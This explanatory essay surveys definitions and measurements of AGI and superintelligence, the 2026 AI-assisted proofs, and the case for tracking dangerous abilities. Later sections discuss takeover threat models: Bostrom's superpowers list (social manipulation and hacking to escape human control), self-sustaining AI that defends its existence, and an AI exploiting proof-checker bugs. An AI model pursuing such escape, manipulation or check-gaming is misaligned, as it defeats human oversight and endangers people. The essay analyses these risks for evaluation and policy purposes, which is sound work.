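Here $s_i$ is the score for one ability and $n$ is the number of abilities. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates the result for values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages them. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. An AI with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth would score about 38%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

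The formula fails if a score is zero and $p$ is negative, because it would involve dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which can stand for the smallest competence a test could detect. With this replacement, Fourati's table gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, using an earlier set of scores that add up to 58, although the text describes it as near zero.

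That 16% depends as much on the choice of one millionth as on GPT-5's performance. With one zero among ten abilities, a number a thousand times larger would double the geometric mean, and one a thousand times smaller would halve it. The overall score depends much less on this choice. If the zero were left as zero and the geometric and harmonic means counted as 0, GPT-5 would still get about 22%.

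Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Fourati cites these scores in support of the stricter measure because they are closer to its 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't necessarily comparable.

A more basic problem with letting one zero dominate is that a blind person would score zero for visual processing, yet nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities, because with enough subdivisions almost everybody would score zero on something. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one part of it, working out a hidden rule from feedback. Taking a weighted geometric mean of the parts reduces the 70% to 19%.

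The zero for memory matters because so much work depends on remembering what happened yesterday. A better formula would give more weight to abilities that other abilities rely on, but someone would have to decide which abilities those are.

### Definitions based on work and money

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a higher bar than matching an ordinary person, because the AI has to be better than people at work they do for a living. Morris and colleagues place this definition at about their Exceptional level, just below superintelligence. They place Legg's older description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, two levels lower.

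This approach has an advantage because economists already measure the value of work. But some abilities that seem to be part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and understanding other people's feelings, don't have a clear price. An AI might also be able to do a job that laws prohibit it from doing or that customers won't let it do. Much valuable work is also physical, so if plumbing and nursing count, an AGI would need a good robot body. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such work, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

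OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a much simpler test, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make enormous sums. Profit also depends on costs and competition. If two companies had equally capable AIs and started a price war, neither might make a profit. A superintelligence that its owners kept secret would earn nothing, so under this test superintelligence could arrive before AGI.

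OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because Microsoft's rights depended on it. According to 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, a contract revision in October 2025 stopped OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had built AGI. A panel of independent experts would have to confirm any such claim, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until they did. In April 2026 the companies replaced this condition with a fixed date, so the payments run until 2030 whether or not anybody builds AGI.

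*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures what an AI gets done by its economic output and also by how well it uses tools, improves itself and works with others. The paper presents these measures as a complement to the ten-part score, which tests the AI's mental abilities and not what it achieves in the world.

### Learning, and the problem of conflicting verdicts

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a person or machine acquires new skills. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, since an AI might do well at a task only because it has seen millions of similar examples. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people despite having read far less. By this standard, a superintelligence might start out knowing very little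 and overtake every expert after a little training.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning by putting an AI in unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

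These families of definition can lead to different conclusions about the same AI, even when everyone accepts the same evidence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied them to the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based purely on task performance. It failed under the Levels of AGI, the ten-part score and Chollet's definition. It could not be settled under the economic definition, which required evidence that AI was replacing workers. Under a sixth position, the question itself is rejected because AGI is too vague a term for a yes-or-no answer.

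Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and newer models might get different verdicts. But the word "many" in the claim is enough to cause the disagreement, regardless of the scoring details, because an AI can outperform people at many tasks while being useless at many others. Better evidence about the AI's abilities would not settle which of those facts matters more.

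### Can an AI be superhuman before it is AGI?

An AI can be superhuman in many fields without being an AGI, because definitions of AGI usually require a minimum level of ability in almost every field. For example, a definition might require an AGI to match the median skilled adult at 90 of 100 equally important tasks. An AI that exactly matches the median at 90 tasks and is hopeless at the other ten would then be an AGI. One that beats every human at 80 tasks and is hopeless at the other 20 would not, although it could do far more for science, and possibly far more harm.

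The AI of late 2026 looks stronger in some expert fields than at ordinary work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

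Reliability is part of the problem. The same article reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Most employers would want better than 80%. The percentile cut-offs in the Levels of AGI don't specify how often an AI has to succeed, so testers who chose different success rates could put the same model at different levels.

Even in mathematics, where AI is strongest, VentureBeat observed that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results. Whether this counts against calling the AI superhuman depends on whether the task is only to prove a theorem or also to decide which theorems are worth proving.

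Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are and lack only the breadth that AGI requires. The step from AGI to superintelligence could therefore be short. If most of an AI's failures come from lacking one ability, such as long-term memory, adding that ability could turn a system that isn't yet an AGI into one that is better than nearly everybody at nearly everything. That may be partly why people have begun to use the two terms interchangeably.

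The step would still be long under Genewein and colleagues' own definition of superintelligence, which compares the AI with tens of thousands of experts working together. The failures may also have many separate causes. In that case, AI would meet the various definitions of AGI one at a time over several years, with no obvious moment when AGI arrived.

### What company leaders mean when they call AGI near

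When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, noted that neither had defined AGI or given a test for it.

Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI did not officially announce that it had built AGI. Brockman was only suggesting that people might one day look back on Astra as the beginning of an era, much as the smartphone era began with phones that lacked most of today's features. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, called Astra "proto-AGI" because nobody had shown that it was better than people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's own charter requires of AGI.

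A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement. He replied that the term AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of an idea about the company's mission. According to 虎嗅网, three OpenAI executives gave different answers at about that time. One said AGI would arrive by the end of the year, another said the company was 80% of the way there, and the third said AGI was now mostly a matter of spirit. An outsider can't check any of these claims without knowing what the executives would count as AGI.

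Elon Musk offered a clearer standard that week when he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do all digital work independently, meaning every task that doesn't involve physically changing the world. This is stricter than OpenAI's charter in that it covers all such work, not just most of it. But an AI could meet Musk's standard by doing each job adequately, while the charter requires it to outperform people.

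Google DeepMind also considers AGI close, and in September 2026 it launched an institute to study what comes afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The following month, its co-founder Demis Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that he expected AGI within two to three years. He uses the term to mean human-level cognition across the full range of human abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). The AI would learn only what people knew in 1911 and then have to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

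Almost no human could pass that test. It compares the AI with one of the best physicists in history doing his best work, so an AI that passed would be far above the median human in at least one field. If it were equally good in every other field, it would meet several of the looser definitions of superintelligence.

Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has made a forecast about a lower standard, which he calls "Minimal AGI". The name suggests the low end of the range, close to his old description of a machine that can do what people typically can. Legg's forecast could therefore come true before Hassabis's standard is met, because an AI could be capable of most people's mental work and still have no chance of discovering relativity.

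## How can anyone tell that an AI surpasses the best human experts?

To show that an AI surpasses the best human experts, testers have to measure both. The experts are often harder to measure because they are busy and expensive and will remember the questions if they retake a test, whereas a company can run a model through the same test a thousand times overnight. Testers can avoid measuring the experts by using problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and whose answers a computer can check. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several such problems in mathematics and computer science, but most expert work is much harder to check.

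### Recruiting the experts

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks. All had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The study paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review of it, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. At least two people then attempted each task under the same limits on time and computing power, with the same AI model writing the code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

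Each of these choices can affect who wins. Without time to prepare, an expert who last thought about a topic two years ago would be competing against a model trained on much of the literature. Giving everybody the same coding model keeps the test from becoming a contest in programming speed. Banning other AI help makes the experts rely on their own knowledge and judgment, but the test then doesn't show how the AI would compare with experts using their normal tools.

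The comparison also depends on how the experts are paid and how long they have. Someone on a flat fee may stop at the first passable answer, so a bonus for good work probably gives a better idea of what experts can do. An AI might be ahead after an hour because it reads and writes quickly, but behind after a month because the expert has learned more from early failures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends measuring speed alongside correctness, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

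Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. If an AI solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An expert who gets one attempt and succeeds half the time would look worse, despite being more than twice as reliable. Giving the AI ten attempts is reasonable if the right answer is easy to recognise, as with the combination to a safe, but misleading if choosing among ten plausible answers is the hard part, as it often is in medicine.

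Extra software can matter as much as extra attempts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* favours testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But it acknowledges the awkward consequence that a model then counts as more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

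Readers can only judge such choices if they know about them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, companies that use a human baseline should report how many people took part, how well they did, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. A company without a human baseline should explain why, and should provide and justify another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. These are mostly rules about disclosure, so a company could follow them with a baseline of only three graduate students, as long as it reported this.

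### The average expert and the best expert

"AI beats human experts" can mean that an AI beats the average expert, most experts, the best expert who took the test, or the best expert alive. A small study can easily support the first three claims even when the last is false.

Suppose a field has 10,000 experts whose scores on a test follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. An AI that scores 78 would beat about 96% of them. If testers recruited ten of these experts at random, the AI would have roughly a 70% chance of beating all ten. But about 360 experts in the field would still outscore it, and the best would probably score almost 99.

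The best score in a sample depends heavily on the size of the sample. The probability that one randomly chosen expert scores below $x$, measured in standard deviations from the average, is $\Phi(x)$. The probability that all $n$ experts do is $\Phi(x)^n$. The expected value of the best score, $M_n$, is therefore

$$E[M_n]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve. The next table gives the results, along with the corresponding scores in the example.

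| Experts tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best score | Chance of including someone from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 66 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 75 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 85 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 92 | Over 99.9% |

Most tests of AI don't have the budget for a thousand experts. Some tasks in *TasteVal* had only two people each. If they had been chosen at random, the better of the two would on average outrank only two-thirds of the field. The researchers instead chose people from leading laboratories, who are probably better than average. Comparing the AI with the best human attempt at each task also makes the baseline harder to beat, because different people can set the standard on different tasks. Even so, this baseline is not equivalent to the best expert alive.

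Because of luck, the top score in a sample can overstate how good the best person in the sample is, even while it understates how good the best person in the world is. The top scorer among a hundred people is probably very good, but she probably also had a good day and might do worse if she took the test again. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* uses the 99th percentile as its highest benchmark instead of the maximum, partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

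A 99th-percentile score can also mislead if the people in the sample aren't experts, and the DeepMind framework uses a sample of adults in general. If one adult in a thousand is a chemist, an AI could know more chemistry than 99% of adults but less than every chemist. Under the framework, any AI that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten of the abilities covered needs further scrutiny, because no practical sample will include the full range of human ability.

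The normal distribution is also an assumption. In a field where a few people are extraordinarily good, the best expert could be even further above the average than the table indicates. Those few may also be the least likely to give up a day for a stranger's test. The best experts are easier to identify in chess, where players have competed in tournaments for more than a century. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people already knew that he was a strong enough opponent. Diplomacy and organic chemistry have no world championship that would identify their best experts.

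### When nobody can mark the answers

An ordinary exam becomes less useful as the AI approaches the level of the people who wrote it. If four out of a hundred answers in the answer key are wrong, an AI that gets everything right will score 96%, while one that repeats the experts' mistakes will score 100%. Having a panel judge the answers doesn't fully solve this, because the judges may prefer an argument they can follow to a better one they can't. When only a few people understand a question, it can be hard even to find someone who can judge its difficulty.

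Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Factoring a large number might take years, but a computer can check the answer instantly by multiplying the factors together. It is also easy to see who won a game or whether a program crashes. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted conversion of Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Engineers can check such a conversion by giving the old and new versions the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Matching outputs are good evidence but not conclusive, since the two versions might still differ on an input nobody tried. Code that works can also be very hard to maintain.

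Formal proofs are the best case. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write a mathematical proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Checking only requires following the rules, so the checker doesn't need to be cleverer than whoever found the proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof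 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Nobody could have refereed that proof by hand, but the Lean community certified it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in the library, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

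The checkers are software too, so they can have bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs earlier in the year. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but in response built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community used this checker on the Riemann proof.

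Torres reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in the usual way for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

### Do the proofs of 2026 surpass the best experts?

An AI that solves a famous open problem has succeeded where the best living experts tried and failed. Evaluators don't need to recruit experts for comparison, because experts have already been working on the problem for decades. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the experts didn't have the AI's computing power and the AI could learn from all their published attempts.

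The invariant subspace problem is a good example. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved transformation (strictly, every bounded linear operator) of a Hilbert space, a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, maps some smaller part of the space into itself, much as a spinning globe leaves its axis in place. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Claude model found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and helped to improve the writing.

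Human experts had struggled even to guess the right answer. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap emerged within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo had helped to show in the 1980s that the answer is no for a broader class of spaces. In 2023 he posted a paper arguing that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces, but Claude's counterexample rules that out.

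Claude had some help from another AI. On 5 November, while working on the proof, it read a construction that OpenAI had published in October for a less ambitious version of the problem. Mathematicians often build on each other's work, so this hardly disqualifies the result. The formal version also left some room for doubt, because no machine can check that a Lean statement means what a paper's author intended. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) worked through every definition in the formal statement and found that the statement matches the Hilbert-space problem, not the easier one that Enflo had helped to solve. The proof also passed three separate checkers.

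The Riemann proof is harder to interpret as a comparison between AI and people. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the mathematics, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. The work took months, and he says that an important suggestion near the end came from Claude. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that a leading mathematician with Claude can outperform every mathematician without it, but weaker evidence that Claude alone can, since nobody knows how far either would have got without the other.

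Human guidance matters less for the results OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counted 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. The results included a solution to the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and a method of multiplying large matrices that is faster in theory than any previously known. OpenAI released Lean proofs of both.

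OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved roughly 9% of them. People had solved none of these problems before then, so 9% is a better result than it would be on an exam, and the model's failures don't show that people are better. Its successes don't all count equally, because beating the best experts is much less impressive on a problem they never seriously tried. Generations of mathematicians have worked on some open problems, while others may have had a few weeks of attention from three people.

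P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that solving it will need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But Fortnow admits to a poor record with such predictions. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of a researcher's proofs and verifying them, and less than five years later it was finding proofs itself.

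### A theoretical result with little practical use

Even a result that no human could find may have little immediate effect on the world. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic soon released its own refutation. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which someone has to set a collection of true-or-false variables so that every one of a list of conditions holds. It states that any method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $c$ is some fixed number greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method as

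$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

In effect, $c$ is no longer fixed and shrinks towards zero as the puzzle grows. This refutes the hypothesis, but $c$ shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$ and taking logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying $n$ is 1 at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to a half until there are $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Fortnow expects that no version of the method will ever beat the standard one in practice. The new method also gives nothing new for some related problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

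People were still useful after the AI had finished. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, though they didn't aim for the best possible bound. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's as the place to start for anyone who wants to understand the result. That is one expert's advice and not a controlled comparison, but explaining ideas is a large part of what mathematicians do, and a Lean checker can't measure it. The Riemann proof still needs to be explained, since, as Torres notes, the checks show that it is correct but not why.

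Most of these comparisons also leave out cost. Genewein and colleagues say that the most advanced AI can do such things only with a great deal of money and computing power. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given job falls by three quarters each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An AI could therefore surpass the best experts at a task several years before it was cheap enough to be worth using.

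### From mathematics to nearly all cognitive tasks

If testers could draw tasks at random from a list of everything people do with their minds, they could test a claim about "nearly all" of them with a fairly small sample. An AI that outperformed the best humans at only 95% of tasks would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of winning on all 59 randomly chosen tasks. A perfect record on 59 tasks would be fairly strong evidence that the AI was better at more than 95% of all tasks.

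Nobody has such a list. Researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to set and mark, and AI developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Many mathematical tasks fit both descriptions. If AI proved a hundred more theorems, it would be even clearer that AI is superhuman at proving theorems, but this would be weak evidence that it is superhuman at negotiating or running a school.

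*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* identifies large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition, which includes knowing how much one knows. Many of the better tests in other areas are public, though the framework recommends keeping questions private and having outsiders audit the results. Creativity is even harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as good, especially when the work is very unusual. A panel could probably agree that an AI's novel was competent, but would have much more trouble deciding whether the AI was a better novelist than anyone alive.

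Results outside mathematics are more mixed, and often involve a less demanding comparison. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, is strong evidence that it learns the rules of unfamiliar environments more efficiently than most people. But Astra was measured against the median person, so the result doesn't show how it would compare with the best puzzle-solvers.

Astra also scored much lower on office work than on research mathematics, but a low score doesn't by itself mean that people would do better. An experienced person would probably still do better than the AI at running the San Francisco shop. The AI was bad at paying the rent on time and refusing some requests for leave, which are routine parts of a manager's job. The shop's losses in its first four months are weaker evidence, because plenty of human shopkeepers also lose money that early and nobody ran an identical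 shop for comparison.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing an AI on the complete job it will do, as well as on its separate abilities. That would catch failures like the shop's, which may come from forgetting an obligation or being too agreeable rather than from a lack of intelligence on a given question. It would also be slow, because it may take years to find out whether a person or an AI is good at running a business, whereas a proof checker can check the proof of a theorem within a day.

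## Why watch particular abilities instead of general intelligence?

Nobody can yet test an AI on nearly everything people do with their minds, but testers can find out whether it can break into a particular computer network. This is part of the case for watching a few dangerous abilities instead of waiting for AGI or superintelligence. The full argument has four premises:

1. AI acquires abilities unevenly, so a dangerous one may arrive while the AI is still poor at other things.
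2. A single ability can be enough for a catastrophe.
3. Few people have the expertise to cause such a catastrophe, and AI could give it to many more.
4. Testers can measure a particular ability, but they can't measure general intelligence in a way that shows how dangerous an AI is.

If all four premises are true, a government that waited for AGI might act too late. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that policy follow progress in its three chosen abilities instead. But the premises are stronger for some abilities than for others, and their strength also depends on whether the danger comes from a person using the AI or from the AI itself.

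### From cognitive superpowers to savants

Bostrom's 2014 book has a chapter on "cognitive superpowers", the abilities that would be most useful to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
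- hacking, for stealing money and computing hardware, and also for escaping control
- technology research, for developing weapons, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

Hacking is on Bostrom's list of superpowers, virology would come under technology research, and automated AI research is close to intelligence amplification. But Bostrom's threshold is far higher than the recent ones, because he counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI as good as one excellent hacker would have no superpowers, though it could be very useful to a criminal gang. Bostrom was asking what an AI would need to overpower everyone, while Hendrycks and colleagues also ask what it could do for one malicious person.

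Later writers claimed, with little argument, that an AI could be dangerous with fewer abilities. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, wrote that a superintelligence with only some of the skills Bostrom describes could do substantial damage. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, wrote that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority "in a few strategic domains" is sufficient. He makes this claim in a single sentence near the end of a paper on another subject, and the sentence doesn't name the domains.

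Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, makes a much fuller argument in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). Sotos calls a computing system a "savant" if it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. The paper argues that no intelligence can hurt anyone without some means of acting on the world, and that the most dangerous means, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology, already exist and are under human control. Stalin, for example, didn't need superintelligence to do harm because he controlled the Soviet security services. A malicious person with the right savant could therefore do much of what people fear from a malicious superintelligence, and probably sooner.

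Sotos also tries to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add. Suppose $N$ people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability $P$ of doing so in any given year. The time that civilisation has an even chance of surviving, in years, is

$$T=\frac{\ln 0.5}{N\ln(1-P)}\approx\frac{0.69}{NP}$$

If there are 3,000 such people and $P$ is one in a million, $T$ is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same $P$ would shorten $T$ by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, $T$ is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

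A superintelligence might be far more dangerous than one person. Sotos considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which makes it equivalent to 50,000 of these people. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut $T$ from 231 years to about 13, so it would be important. The title is right only if a great many people can already end civilisation, or soon will be able to.

Sotos adds that a savant for biotechnology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to include one. This doesn't follow, because a very general AI might become superhuman at biology and at everything else in the same year. Whether the savant comes first depends on how unevenly AI develops.

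### Seven types of AI that could matter

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists seven types of AI, some of which could arrive before AGI. Three of the seven are pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI and recursive AI.

| Type | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure |
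| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| AGI | Match or exceed the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult |
| Recursive AI | Do all AI research and development without people, creating markedly better AI |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

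The kinds of AI on the list may not arrive in the order listed. A cyberwarfare AI might lose points on the paper's AGI test because it can't tell which of two musical notes is higher, yet still be able to attack a power station. A self-sustaining AI might not be very clever, since weeds survive and spread without understanding anything. Superintelligence could hardly come before AGI, because it has to surpass people at almost everything. Replacement AI might come well after superintelligence, because it also has to be cheap. A superintelligence that cost a million dollars an hour to run would replace few workers.

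### Do abilities arrive separately?

People sometimes ask why anyone should worry about AI before it can do everything a human can. One reply in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is that AI has not mastered tasks in order of how easy they are for humans. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape that rising water slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. AI can now do a lot of theorem proving, while robots are still learning to fold towels. So the ten years of training that people need to become virologists are little reason to expect AI to master virology late.

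A possible objection is that a general measure might give enough warning by itself, because an AI's abilities tend to improve together. *A Definition of AGI* cites research showing that many abilities are highly correlated with the computing power developers use to train a model, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that knowledge useful for hacking and biological attacks grows alongside general ability.

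Abilities can rise together and still reach a dangerous level at different times. Suppose three successive models score 30, 60 and 90 on a hacking test and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of office work. The scores are perfectly correlated, yet if 50 is the level that matters, the second model reaches it in hacking and none reaches it in office work. The correlation would help with forecasting, but only after someone had measured hacking separately and learned how the two scores were related.

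### Is one ability enough?

A human attacker already has a motive, a memory, money and a pair of hands. If she lacks only expertise, an AI that supplies it may be enough, even if the AI is useless at everything else. This makes Sotos's combination of a person and a savant plausible.

An AI acting by itself would need more. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that people could lose control of an AI that is skilled at deception or persuasion, or one that combines expertise in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. An AI that hacked brilliantly but couldn't plan more than an hour ahead might do a lot of damage, though it would probably struggle to keep control of anything for long.

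A single outstanding ability can be alarming even in an AI with weaknesses, because people can make up for many of them. For example, somebody can keep notes for an AI that has no long-term memory. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, which implies that one outstanding ability shouldn't be very alarming. The analogy is reasonable for an AI working alone, but it leaves out the help people can give.

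AI research is a special case because an AI that is good at it could use it to develop the abilities it lacks. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that uses its skill at AI research to build its own social skills. If this worked well enough, an AI that started with that one ability could eventually gain all six superpowers.

The damage also depends on how quickly other people can respond. In the discussion below the guide, one reader worried about an AI so good at trading shares that it collected trillions of dollars. Another replied that people would close the stock markets permanently before letting one trader become that dominant. A pathogen that is already spreading is harder to stop, because people can't recall it the way they can close a market in an afternoon.

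### Is expertise what stops attackers?

A hypothetical example shows why giving expertise to more people could matter so much. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to cause a catastrophe and one person in a million would misuse it. The expected number of attackers is 0.001, so the chance that at least one exists is about 0.1%. If AI gives the same skill to 10 million people who are no more malicious, the expected number rises to 10, and the chance of at least one attacker is over 99.99%.

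This result depends on expertise being the only barrier. A real attacker might also need money, equipment, practical experience and a way to avoid getting caught. Suppose half of malicious experts could get past these other barriers, because they already have laboratories and years of practice, but only one in 20,000 malicious novices could, even with an AI's help.

| Invented case | People with the skill | Share of malicious people who get past the other barriers | Expected catastrophes |
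|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no other barriers | 1,000 experts | All | 0.001 |
| AI, no other barriers | 10 million | All | 10 |
| No AI, other barriers | 1,000 experts | Half | 0.0005 |
| AI, other barriers | 1,000 experts and about 10 million novices | Half of the experts, 1 in 20,000 novices | 0.001 |

With the other barriers in place, AI doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by 10,000. If one malicious novice in 200 could get past those barriers, the risk would rise about a hundredfold. Estimating the risk therefore requires judging how much the other barriers would stop, as well as knowing that AI has made expertise common. The strength of those barriers varies between threats. A hacker can often work at home on an ordinary computer, while growing a virus requires a laboratory.

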